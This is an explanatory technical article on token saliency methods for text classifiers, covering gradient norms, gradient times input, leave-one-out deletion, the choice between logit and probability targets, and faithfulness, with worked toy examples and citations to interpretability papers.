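# Token saliency methods for finding sensitive words in text classifiers: gradients, deletion and interaction effects

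## What a text classifier computes and what makes a word sensitive

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into fixed categories, such as positive and negative film reviews or toxic and harmless online comments. Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers adjusted during training. Nobody can tell from those numbers why a particular review was classified as negative. Token saliency methods partly address this problem by scoring each word, or piece of a word, for its influence on the classifier's output. Software usually shows the scores as coloured highlights over the text. The scores are quick to compute but harder to interpret, because "influence" can mean several things, and a word can have a lot of one kind and almost none of another.

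### From a film review to a probability

An official tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, includes the short review "this is such an amazing movie!" The tutorial's classifier is a small version of BERT, a widely used neural network for language, with one extra layer on top. After training on 20,000 labelled reviews, it classifies about 85% of unseen reviews correctly.

The software first cuts the text into tokens, the units that the classifier works on. The six words and exclamation mark in this review make seven tokens, but longer or rarer words often break into several pieces. The software then adds a marker at each end and replaces every token with its number in a fixed vocabulary, so that "amazing" becomes 6429 and "movie" becomes 3185. These numbers are only labels, and their size has no meaning. The network's first layer therefore looks up an embedding for each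 token, a list of numbers (512 in this model) that is learned during training and represents the token inside the network. An embedding can be changed by a tiny amount, which is impossible with a word like "amazing", and several saliency methods depend on this.

Further layers, four in this model, then recompute each token's list in the light of the other tokens. Hugging Face's *Behind the pipeline*, a course chapter from a company that distributes language models, describes the last stage: a small "head" takes the result of all this mixing and reduces it to one number per class. Such a number is a logit, the classifier's raw score for a class before conversion into a probability. TensorFlow's model has a single logit z, for "positive", and the sigmoid function turns it into a probability:

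p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logit z is the logarithm of the odds, z = ln(p / (1 − p)), so a logit of 0 means a probability of one half. The model's probability for the amazing movie is 0.999361, a logit of about 7.4. For "The movie was terrible..." it is 0.001032, a logit of about −6.9. If a classifier has two logits, one for each class, the difference between them is the log odds. Hugging Face's example "I hate this so much!" scores 4.1692 for negative and −3.3464 for positive, a difference of 7.5156, which gives "negative" a probability of 0.9995.

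The size of a change depends on whether one measures it in the logit or the probability. Lowering the logit by 1 from 7.4 reduces the probability only from 0.9994 to 0.9983, but lowering it by 1 from 0.5 reduces the probability from 0.62 to 0.38 and changes the predicted class.

The TensorFlow model also gives some odd results. It gives "The movie was meh." a 0.86 probability of being positive but "The movie was okish." only 0.02, though few readers would judge the two so differently. Because the sentences differ in one word, it is easy to see which word caused the change, but this would not be obvious in a review of three hundred words.

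### Derivatives and the ReLU function

Suppose someone adds 0.001 to one of the 512 numbers in the embedding of "amazing" and the logit rises by 0.002. The ratio of the two changes is 2. The derivative of the logit with respect to that number is the value this ratio approaches as the added amount shrinks towards zero. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, likewise describe it as an infinitesimal change in the output divided by the infinitesimal change in the input that caused it. If the derivative is zero, the output is flat at that point. Each token has 512 derivatives, one for each number in its embedding, and together they form its gradient. The gradient describes the slope only at the current input, and the slope a little further on may be quite different.

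The slope of a network's output can differ from one input to another because networks contain nonlinear steps. The simplest is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, z), so ReLU(3) is 3 and ReLU(−2) is 0. Its slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, with a corner at zero. BERT uses a smooth variant called GELU.

Without nonlinear steps, a stack of weighted sums would reduce to a single weighted sum, in which each word adds a fixed amount regardless of the other words. Some trained classifiers come close to this. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) trained a very shallow network on film reviews and found that it behaved almost linearly. The five scoring methods they compared gave equivalent results on this network, but different results on their deeper and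 recurrent networks.

### Three questions behind the word "sensitive"

Someone who calls a classifier "sensitive to the word *amazing*" could have any of these questions in mind:

- Would a small change to the token's embedding move the output?
- Would removing the token move the output?
- How much of the present output is due to the token?

Ancona and colleagues use an investment example to distinguish the effect of a small change in an input from that input's share of the output. A simple model predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments: C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. An extra dollar in the second investment adds almost ten times as much as an extra dollar in the first, so the prediction is far more sensitive to x₂. But if the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the predicted capital is $115,000, of which $105,000 comes from the first investment and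 $10,000 from the second. Ranking the investments by sensitivity therefore puts x₂ first, while ranking them by contribution puts x₁ first. Both rankings are correct, but a person deciding where to put the next dollar needs the sensitivity ranking, and a person asking where the money came from needs the contribution ranking.

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, propose distinguishing sensitivity from saliency for text. Sensitivity is how much a change in the input changes the output. Saliency is the marginal effect of each input word on the prediction. They take the distinction from work by Ancona's group, whose earlier 2017 paper draws much the same contrast between "local" and "global" attribution. In these terms, the gradient score measures sensitivity, while gradient times input, which multiplies the derivatives by the word's embedding, measures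 saliency. A model can be highly sensitive at some position in a text even if the word there contributed little to the prediction.

Bastings and Filippova also count deletion, the direct test of removal, among the saliency methods. In the investment example, deletion correctly measures each investment's share of the output, since removing the second investment lowers the prediction by exactly the $10,000 it contributed. But if a review contains both "amazing" and "superb", removing either word may leave the logit almost unchanged because the other is enough. It would be strange to conclude that neither word contributed to the high score. We should therefore distinguish the effect of removing a word from its share of the output, at least until we know that the words do not overlap or work jointly.

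Measuring each word's share of the output also requires a point of comparison. Shrikumar and colleagues use a reference input, a neutral input chosen to suit the problem. In their method, the contributions of all the inputs must add up to the difference between the actual output and the output on the reference. They suggest choosing the reference by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For a film review, the reference could reasonably be an empty text, a text of blanks or an average review, and the shares can change with the choice.

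Saliency methods can disagree drastically about the same prediction. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which four common methods score the tokens of one film-review sentence for the same BERT classifier. The gradient score ranks the token "eastwood" highest in the sentence, gradient times input and a third method rank it lowest, and the fourth ranks it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the model associated certain actors' names with a verdict could not tell whether this example supported the suspicion. Different definitions of importance explain some of the disagreement, but most of these methods are meant to identify the tokens that mattered most for the prediction, and they cannot all be right about "eastwood".

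Other papers use "sensitivity" in different senses from Bastings and Filippova's. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), "Sensitivity" is the requirement that a scoring method give a feature a nonzero score if an input and its reference differ only in that feature and get different predictions. Ancona and colleagues use "Sensitivity-n" for another property, which concerns sums of scores over groups of n features.

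### Matching the question to the task

One common task is to find a shortcut, a rule that the model learned from its training data and that will fail on slightly different data. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier research in which BERT classifiers trained on film reviews learned to ignore most of the text whenever it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". The developer wants to know what share of the output is due to each word, over many reviews. Deleting the rating is a good check, since this should change the classification if the model relies on the shortcut. Matching the question to the task helps with interpreting a score, but a score that addresses the right question may not perform best. In the paper by Bastings and colleagues, a method often dismissed as too simple did remarkably well at finding shortcuts in BERT.

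Finding a replacement word that changes the label is a different task. Ancona and colleagues class it as local attribution, which concerns how the input should change to produce a desired change in the output. *Salience Maps for Text*, a tutorial for Google's model-inspection software, the Learning Interpretability Tool, gives an example in which a classifier labels "a sometimes tedious film" as negative. Replacing "sometimes" with "often" doesn't change the label, but replacing "tedious" with "exciting" changes it to positive, with very high confidence. Derivatives can suggest where to try such swaps, but the new sentence still has to be run through the classifier, because the new word's embedding is quite different from the old one's and a slope measured at the old embedding may mislead.

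Another purpose is to explain a single decision. If a moderation filter blocks someone's comment, knowing the effect of an infinitesimal change to an embedding is of little use to them. They may want to know which words got it blocked, which is a question about each word's share of the score, or whether it would have gone through without a particular word, which is a question about removal. These questions can have different answers for the same comment, so an explanation should make clear which one it answers.

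### Faithfulness and plausibility

Highlighted words can look right to a reader and still misdescribe the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process; for token scores, that means how well they match what the model used. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) adds that an explanation can be convincing whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was right.

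In their worst case, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. It would be safer to give the judge no explanation.

Highlights can look sensible to people, and even help them, without reflecting how the classifier works. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the classifier is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the more sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although no highlight has anything to do with how the classifier works. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness directly, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Ancona and colleagues similarly object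 that judging by eye favours methods that match the viewer's expectations. This is a serious problem in debugging, where the useful finding is often the one that looks absurd. For example, if the "okish" verdict depended on the full stop, a faithful method would highlight the full stop.

Bastings and Filippova conclude that faithfulness is a model developer's main concern and plausibility a lesser one, because the model need not agree with human intuition. There is much less agreement on how to measure faithfulness. Experimenters can plant an artificial word that decides the label, so they know the right answer beforehand, but for ordinary text they have to rely on indirect tests. According to the 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, these tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models, so validating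 faithfulness remains an open problem.

Faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation loses something because it simplifies, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a determined critic will find a counterexample to any method. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. Highlights have a particular weakness because using them as explanations assumes that the parts of the input contribute independently of each other. Jacovi and Goldberg note this assumption without endorsing it.

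### Two toy classifiers

It is easier to learn what a score means from two tiny classifiers than from real ones, for which nobody knows the right answer. Each tiny classifier looks for two words, a and b, and represents each word as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. This number stands in for the word's embedding, and the classifier's output stands in for the logit.

The OR rule is 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), a small network that Shrikumar and colleagues use to illustrate a weakness of several scoring methods. Its one ReLU unit gives 1 when both words are missing and 0 when either appears, and the output is 1 minus that value. The rule fits words like "amazing" and "superb", either of which is enough to make a review positive.

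The AND rule is ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b are each 1 if their word is present and 0 if not. The −1 acts as a threshold, so one word only brings the sum up to zero and the second pushes it above. A rating such as "3 out of 10" works this way, since neither "3" nor "10" alone is a sign of a bad review. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) uses this unit as the straightforward way for a network to compute "both of these are present", then shows how a network could pack many such computations into far fewer units.

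| a | b | OR rule: 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) | AND rule: ReLU(a + b − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formulas also work for values between 0 and 1, so we can take their derivatives. When a is 0.5 and b is 0, the OR rule gives 0.5 and the AND rule gives 0.

The OR and AND classifiers both output 1 on a text that contains both words, so we can't tell from the output whether either word alone would have been enough, as under the OR rule, or both were needed, as under the AND rule.

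## Gradient and gradient-times-input scores

A token's gradient has as many numbers as its embedding (512 in TensorFlow's film-review model), but highlighting requires one number per token. The gradient score is the size of the gradient. The gradient-times-input score is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, which is calculated by multiplying each number in the gradient by the corresponding number in the embedding and adding up the results.

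Gradient scores came from image classification. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) started from a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight, so the size of the weight shows how much the pixel matters. Near a given image, a linear function approximates a deep network, and its weights are the network's derivatives with respect to the pixel values. Each pixel in a colour photograph has three values and therefore three derivatives, so they used the largest absolute value as the pixel's score. A word embedding has hundreds of values, and their derivatives must also be combined into one score. Pixels share one range of values, which makes their weights roughly comparable, but embedding vectors can differ a lot in length, so a word with a small gradient may still contribute a good deal to the output.

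### Computing the scores

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, describe most of these steps for a BERT classifier:

1. Cut the text into tokens and look up an embedding for each position.
2. Run the classifier forward on these embeddings. Switch off dropout, the random disabling of units during training, or the scores will change from run to run.
3. Choose one output number to explain, such as the logit for "positive".
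4. Run one backward pass. This is the procedure that computes derivatives during training, layer by layer from the output back, but here it continues to the embeddings and leaves the network's weights unchanged.
5. Reduce each token's gradient to one number.
6. Join the scores of word pieces and decide what to do with the markers at the start and end of the text.

Two details of the embedding step can cause silent errors. If "good" occurs twice in a review, the derivative with respect to its entry in the vocabulary table sums the contributions of both occurrences, so the software must take a separate derivative at each position in the text. BERT also adds a position vector to each token's embedding. The gradient is the same with respect to the embedding and this sum, but its dot product with each one differs, so two programs can report different gradient-times-input scores for the same model.

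There is no standard way to combine the scores of word pieces into a score for the whole word. Chiang and Lee use the highest piece score. This suits the gradient score, because a word gains nothing merely from having more pieces. For gradient times input, adding the scores makes more sense, because the linear estimate for zeroing two pieces together is the sum of the estimates for zeroing each one. If "okish" breaks into "ok" with a score of 3 and "ish" with a score of −2, the sum is 1 and the maximum is 3.

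The start and end markers also have embeddings, so they receive scores. BERT classifiers usually compute their prediction from the network's final output at the start marker, and that marker's score can be large, but a high score there does not identify any word in the review. Someone who only wants to highlight words can leave out the markers, preferably before scaling the colours, because a high marker score may make every word look pale.

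### Four ways to reduce a gradient

Let g be a token's gradient, x its embedding and d the number of entries in each. All four formulas below appear in work on text. The last column gives each formula's first-order meaning, which is what it would measure exactly if the output were linear in the embedding.

| Score | Formula | First-order meaning |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | Σ \|gⱼ\| | Largest change in output if every entry may move by up to 1 |
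| L2 norm | √(Σ gⱼ²) | Largest change in output for a move of length 1 in any direction |
| Mean | (1/d) Σ gⱼ | Change in output from adding 1/d to every entry |
| Dot product (gradient times input) | Σ gⱼxⱼ | Drop in output from setting the embedding to zero |

Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) applied Simonyan and colleagues' method to language in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*. They trained three recurrent networks to classify sentiment, with 60 numbers per embedding, and drew the absolute value of every derivative as a heatmap with one row per word. In "I hate the movie", all three networks had high values in the row for "hate". Bastings and colleagues trace the L1 norm to this work, along with the mean absolute value, which is the L1 norm divided by d and so ranks tokens identically. They trace the L2 norm to studies from 2018 and 2019. Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas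 (2014) had already used the dot product in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* to pick out the most telling sentences in film reviews.

The L1 and L2 norms usually agree closely but can order two tokens differently. For example, a gradient of (2, 0) has L1 and L2 norms of 2, while a gradient of (1.2, 1.2) has an L1 norm of 2.4 and an L2 norm of about 1.7.

The plain mean is a poor choice because positive and negative entries cancel. A token with gradient (4, −4) has an L1 norm of 8 but a mean of 0, even though the output is very sensitive to both entries. As the table shows, the mean measures the effect of raising every entry of the embedding by the same small amount, and there is no reason why any two words should differ in that way. Some published work has used the mean anyway, but it did very badly when Bastings and colleagues tested it.

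Summing signed values is harmless in the dot product because each product gⱼxⱼ is one entry's share of a single estimated change. In *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, Harbecke and Alt (2020) correctly sum a word's values for both scores but take absolute values first for the gradient score.

Both norms are always positive or zero, so they cannot distinguish a word that supports the verdict from one that counts against it. The dot product can, because it has a sign, but it is not always the better score. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (Ding and Koehn, 2021) found that it did much better than a norm for models that predict the next word, while Bastings and colleagues found the reverse for BERT classifiers.

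### Gradient times input as an estimate of zeroing

Gradient times input follows from asking what would happen if a token's embedding became a list of zeros. Keep the other tokens fixed and write f(x) for the output as a function of this one embedding. If the embedding moves by a small amount Δ, the first-order Taylor approximation of the new output is

f(x + Δ) ≈ f(x) + g · Δ

To reach zero from x, the embedding has to move by Δ = −x. Putting this in gives f(0) ≈ f(x) − g · x, and therefore

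f(x) − f(0) ≈ g · x

By this estimate, zeroing the embedding would lower the output by 3 if the score is 3 and raise it by 3 if the score is −3. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), an early version of the paper that supplied the OR rule, gives this interpretation of the score.

Denil and colleagues derived the same dot product differently. The classifier can represent a word as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 at the word's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the table of embeddings by this vector gives the word's embedding. Denil and colleagues took the derivative with respect to the 1, which by the chain rule is g · x. Gradient times input therefore measures how fast the output changes as the 1 starts to decrease. Unlike today's version, theirs took the absolute value, which removes the sign, and used the loss, the measure of error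 that training is meant to reduce, instead of a class score. They computed the loss as if the opposite of the classifier's prediction were the correct label.

The estimate is exact if the output is linear in the embedding, as in the investment example. Otherwise its error depends on how much the slope changes between x and zero. Ancona and colleagues show that for an input that is a single number, the true drop equals the input multiplied by the average derivative between zero and the input's present value. Gradient times input uses only the derivative at the present value, so it can be badly wrong when a ReLU switches on or off along the path from zero to that value. Integrated gradients is meant to reduce this error by averaging gradients over such a path.

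### Zero is not a neutral word

Even an exact measure of how zeroing a word's embedding changes the classifier's output may not be what a user wants, because zeroing differs from deletion. Deleting "amazing" from a review shortens it, while zeroing its embedding keeps the length the same and leaves a vector that usually corresponds to no word.

Gradient times input also depends on where the embeddings lie relative to zero, which can differ between classifiers that behave identically. Suppose each embedding consists of two numbers, and an engineer adds (0, 5) to every embedding and changes the first layer to subtract it again. The classifier's outputs and gradients stay the same on every text, but the gradient-times-input score for a token with gradient (0, 2) rises by 10.

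*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* argues that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so an all-zero vector can represent unimportance even though it is not a valid text input. If this holds for a particular model, zero may be a usable reference, but it seems risky to assume so. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) points out that an all-zero vector could lie very close to a word with a specific meaning. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) reports integrated-gradients scores in which its researchers could see no pattern, and guesses that the zero reference was the cause. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), models trained only to predict the next token never learn to treat a zero embedding as missing information.

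One can replace zero with another reference vector r and compute g · (x − r). BERT's mask token is a natural candidate, because BERT learned during its original training to fill in words hidden behind it, but even a supposedly blank token can move the output. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) reports a model's outputs for texts made up entirely of mask tokens or entirely of padding, the filler that brings short texts up to a standard length, where the aim was an output near zero. With 25 tokens, the output was 0.05 for masks and 0.80 for padding; with 100 tokens, it was 0.07 and 1.12. A single mask token gave 1.36, so masks were close to neutral only in the longer texts.

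### Estimating the effect of a replacement

The same approximation works for swapping one token for another, and here no reference is needed. If the new token has embedding x′, the embedding moves by x′ − x, so

f(x′) − f(x) ≈ g · (x′ − x)

Zeroing is the special case x′ = 0, but gradient times input has the opposite sign because it measures a drop. Adding the same vector to every embedding does not change the replacement estimate, because the vector cancels in x′ − x.

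In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) introduced this estimate to find small edits that fool a classifier. They wrote it in terms of one-hot vectors, as the derivative for the new token minus the derivative for the old one, and looked for the swap with the largest estimated increase in the loss. One forward and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every possible swap at every position. Running the classifier on each edited text instead would take about 5.9 million runs for a 200-word review and a vocabulary of 29,493 words, the vocabulary size that Denil and colleagues used.

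Most of the *HotFlip* experiments changed single characters. In one news item, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved the classifier from 57% confidence in "World" to 95% in "Sci/Tech". When Ebrahimi and colleagues wanted several edits, they recomputed the gradient after each one, because the gradient depends on the current text. They also tested whole-word replacements on a film-review classifier. Each new word had to be close in meaning to the old one and the same part of speech, and they did not replace very common words such as "the". Under these rules they found only 41 successful edits of one or two words, about 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. Some of these edits replaced a positive word with a more positive one, such as "good" with "terrific" in a negative review.

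*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, treats such attacks as a kind of explanation, since they show which changes would alter the classifier's prediction. The estimates rely on the slope at the old embedding, so they give only a shortlist of edits to try on the classifier. Harbecke and Alt argue that explanations of text classifiers should not rely on gradients at all, because almost no point around an embedding corresponds to a word. They compared several scores with a method that replaces each word with likely alternatives from a language model and records the average change in the classifier's output. Gradient times input had almost no correlation with that method on any of their three tasks (−0.03, 0.02 and 0.02), while the gradient score had correlations of 0.20 to 0.30. These results are a good reason not to read gradient times input as the effect of swapping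 a word. They are weaker evidence against using it to estimate the effect of zeroing a word's embedding, which is a different intervention.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a classifier's embeddings each have two numbers. The first is high for words about films, and the second is positive for praise and negative for criticism. The word "movie" has the embedding (3, 0), and its gradient in one review is (0, 2). The table compares "movie" with two other tokens.

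| Embedding | Gradient | L1 norm | L2 norm | Mean | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| (10, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 5 |
| (1, −1) | (4, −4) | 8 | 5.7 | 0 | 8 |

For "movie", the gradient score is 2 and gradient times input is 3 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 0. Both are correct, because the output depends on the second entry at this position, but that entry is 0 for "movie", so shrinking its embedding towards zero doesn't change the output to first order. Replacing "movie" with a word of praise at (3, 1), perhaps "masterpiece", moves the embedding by (0, 1) and raises the output by about 2. Replacing it with "flop", at (3, −1), lowers the output by about 2.

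This position is therefore a good place to look for an edit that would change the verdict, and the gradient score identifies it. The position does little to explain the review's present verdict, at least if zero is a sensible point of comparison. In the second row, by contrast, a small change to the embedding has little effect, but the embedding is long and accounts for 5 units of output. The third token is important on every measure except the mean.

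Li and colleagues found a case where gradient scores did not match the words' contributions. Their simplest network classified "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as very negative, but the gradient scores were high for "the plot is interesting" and low for "I hate the movie". When they gave the network only "though the plot is interesting", it classified this as positive with high confidence. The negative classification of the full sentence must therefore have depended on the first clause, despite its low scores. Li and colleagues conclude that first derivatives may be too rough an approximation for a highly nonlinear model.

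### Logit or probability

The choice of output in step 3 also affects the scores. For a classifier with a single logit z, the derivative of the probability p with respect to z is p(1 − p). By the chain rule, each token's probability gradient is

∇p = p(1 − p) ∇z

The factor p(1 − p) depends on the whole text, so it is the same for every token. All four scores shrink by this factor, which leaves the ranking of the tokens unchanged. This fits with what Bastings and colleagues found in their two-class tests, where the choice made no large difference to either of these scores.

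The choice between logit and probability gradients matters when comparing scores between texts. The factor that converts a logit gradient to a probability gradient is about 0.00064 for TensorFlow's "amazing movie" review and about 0.12 for "The movie was meh." Two words with equal logit gradients would differ almost 190-fold in their probability scores, only because the classifier is more confident about one review than the other. An average of probability scores over a whole dataset would mostly reflect the reviews on which the classifier was uncertain.

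Using the probability as the target also makes gradient times input a poor estimate of the size of a word's effect. Suppose one word contributes 4 to the logit and everything else adds up to 0. The probability is 0.982, and zeroing the word would lower it by 0.482, to 0.5. With the logit as the target, gradient times input gives exactly 4. With the probability as the target, the gradient is only 0.0177, so the score is about 0.07. Something similar probably happened in one of Harbecke and Alt's examples, where the largest gradient-times-input score in a sentence was 0.00011 although deleting a single word could change the probability by almost 1. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend computing scores on the value just before the final sigmoid for a similar reason.

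The gradient of one logit can mislead in a two-class classifier with two logits, because the probability depends only on the difference between them. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) shows that adding any function of the input to all the logits leaves every probability unchanged. For example, adding a term that reacts strongly to the word "the" to both logits would give "the" a large gradient score for either class without changing any prediction. The added term cancels in the difference between the logits, which is also the log odds, so its gradient is the ∇z in the formula above. Shrikumar and colleagues instead subtract the average over all classes, which for two classes leaves half the difference.

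With more than two classes, logits and probabilities can rank words differently. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) derives the relation for a method that makes heatmaps of images, and the same algebra holds for gradients. For a class c with probability p_c, and with k running over the other classes,

∇p_c = p_c Σ p_k (∇z_c − ∇z_k)

For instance, suppose a news classifier gives "World" a probability of 0.5, "Sports" 0.4 and "Business" 0.1, and consider two words with one-number embeddings. The first word has logit derivatives of 3, 3 and 0 for the three classes, and the second has 2, 0 and 0. The first word scores higher when the gradient is taken of the "World" logit, 3 against 2, but lower when it is taken of the probability of "World", 0.15 against 0.5, because the first word raises the "Sports" logit as much as the "World" logit.

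*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) generally favours probabilities for image classifiers, except with methods that work poorly when gradients vanish, such as the plain gradient at high confidence. It also suggests the logarithm of the probability as a third option. The gradient of the logarithm is ∇p_c divided by p_c, so it ranks the words in a text exactly as the gradient of the probability does. Dividing by p_c prevents the gradient from shrinking when p_c is close to 0, but not when p_c is close to 1.

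For many purposes the most informative target is the logit of one class minus the logit of a chosen alternative. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, demonstrate this with a language model that continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Gradient times input for "barking" alone usually gives the top score to the word just before the prediction, here "from", which mainly determines the grammatical form of the next word. When the target is the logit of "barking" minus the logit of "crying", the word "dog" counts in favour of "barking". A developer could use the same method to examine why a classifier labelled a news item "World" rather than "Business".

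### Cost and access

Both scores need one forward and one backward pass, whatever the length of the text. A backward pass typically takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so scoring a review takes roughly as long as classifying it three times. Removing the tokens one at a time takes n + 1 forward passes for n tokens, or 301 for a review of 300 tokens. Bastings and Filippova note that computing the gradient takes only one line of code in a framework like TensorFlow. Explaining each further output needs another backward pass, but all the reductions and replacement estimates for one output can reuse the same gradient.

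To compute gradient scores, the user needs the model's weights and embeddings, and software that can differentiate through every layer. A commercial moderation service that accepts a comment and returns a toxicity probability offers none of these. Its users can only edit the comment, send it again and see how the probability changes.

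## Leave-one-out deletion scores

A word's leave-one-out score is how far the classifier's output falls when that word is deleted from the text. Scoring every word this way requires no access to the classifier's weights, so the method works on any classifier. It directly measures the effect of removing a word, whereas gradient times input only estimates that effect from a slope. Choosing how to remove a word is difficult because different ways give different scores.

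### Computing the scores

For a text of n tokens:

1. Run the classifier on the full text and record the output for the class of interest.
2. Make n copies of the text, each with a different token missing. Keep the start and end markers.
3. Run the classifier on every copy.
4. Subtract each copy's output from the output for the full text.

The software can score each copy without the results for the others, so it can process the n + 1 texts in batches. With up to 32 texts per batch, a 300-token review needs ten batches.

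Write x for the full text and x₋ᵢ for the text without token i. The score can use either the probability p or the log-odds z:

probability score = p(x) − p(x₋ᵢ)

log-odds score = z(x) − z(x₋ᵢ)

A negative score means that removing the token raised the output, so the token counted against the class. In a two-class model, a word that counts against "negative" counts equally for "positive". Some papers use base-2 logarithms, which make log-odds scores about 1.44 times as large as natural logarithms do.

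### Ties near certainty

The two formulas always rank the tokens of a text in the same order, because both start from the same full text and p rises whenever z rises. This also holds with more than two classes if z is the log-odds of one class against all the others together. If z is that class's raw logit, the two rankings can differ.

Deletion scores based on probabilities can fail to rank words. The "amazing movie" review from TensorFlow's tutorial has a logit of about 7.4, and a service that rounds probabilities to two decimal places reports 1.00 for any logit above about 5.3. If deleting a word lowers the log-odds by 2, the reported probability stays the same, and the word ties with one that has no effect. Ties can occur even without this rounding, because the 32-bit numbers common in neural network software cannot distinguish a probability from 1 once the logit passes about 17. In *Surrogate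 Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) found log-odds beyond 30 when they put true-or-false questions to GPT-4.1.

Log-probabilities avoid this problem. Some language-model services return them for the few most likely next tokens. Subtracting the log-probability of "false" from that of "true" gives the exact log-odds between the two answers, because the constant that makes all the probabilities add up to 1 cancels. The method fails if the returned list omits one of the answers, which is most likely when the model is very confident. Chlenski and colleagues dropped such cases from their two-answer tests. They also had to exclude the Claude and GPT-5 families, which gave users no log-probabilities.

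### An early study of sentiment words

*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) used deletion to compare three classifiers trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review sentences labelled in five classes from very negative to very positive. All three were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and update an internal state. The simplest classified 45.3% of sentences correctly. An LSTM, which adds gates that control what the state keeps, reached 50.1%, and an LSTM that reads in both directions reached 52.6%.

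Their score is a relative change in the loss, where the loss is −ln p for the correct label. With the sign that their tables use, it is

score = (loss without the word − loss with it) / loss with it

and they averaged it over all the test examples that contained the word. These are some of the results:

| Word | Two-directional LSTM | LSTM | Simple recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 9.5 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
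| worst | 7.7 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| hated | 6.6 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| disaster | 3.7 | 3.4 | 0.02 |

The highest score was 104, for "masterpiece" in the two-directional LSTM. Li and colleagues suggest that the gates help the better networks respond mainly to words that carry sentiment. That may be right, but some of the gap between the columns could also reflect the models' confidence, because dividing by the original loss inflates the scores of a confident model. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.90 scores about 9.5, while a fall from 0.60 to 0.40 scores only 0.8, although the second is more likely to change the predicted class.

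The negative scores were the most useful. Since the score refers to the correct label, a negative value marks a word that misled the classifier. The lowest possible score is −1, which would mean that removing the word eliminated the loss. "Revelatory" scored −0.90 in a negative review that called a film "flat, but with a revelatory performance", where the praise was only a concession. "Bonehead" scored −0.82 in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", where the context turns an insult into praise. Other misleading words described a film's events instead of its quality, or appeared in ironic or hypothetical remarks such as "i should be enjoying this".

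This kind of error analysis needs labelled text. If the target were the predicted class, a word that led the classifier to a wrong answer would get a positive score, like any other influential word.

### Ways of taking a token out

A removal operator is a method for removing a token. Each operator produces a different text to compare with the original, so the scores measure slightly different things.

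| Operator | Question | What it disturbs |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the token | What if the writer had left this word out? | Grammar, and the position of every later token |
| Zero its embedding | What if this place held an all-zero vector? | The vector usually belongs to no word |
| Put in the mask token | What if this word were hidden? | The classifier may not have met the token since its original training |
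| Put in the unknown-word token | What if a word outside the vocabulary stood here? | Grammar, and the token may be rare in training |
| Average over likely replacements | What does this word add to what the context suggests? | Little grammar, but the score now depends on a second model |

*Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) gives an example in which replacing a word and dropping it produce different scores. A classifier gives "The beautiful images and solemn words" a 99.1% probability of being positive. Replacing "beautiful" with the unknown-word token lowers this to 97.6%, while dropping it lowers it only to 98.6%, less than half as large a change in log-odds. Replacing "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" together lowers the probability to 71.7%, while dropping all three lowers it to 88.0%. The single word "words" gets 94.6%, so this classifier is strongly biased towards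 "positive" when the input contains almost no information.

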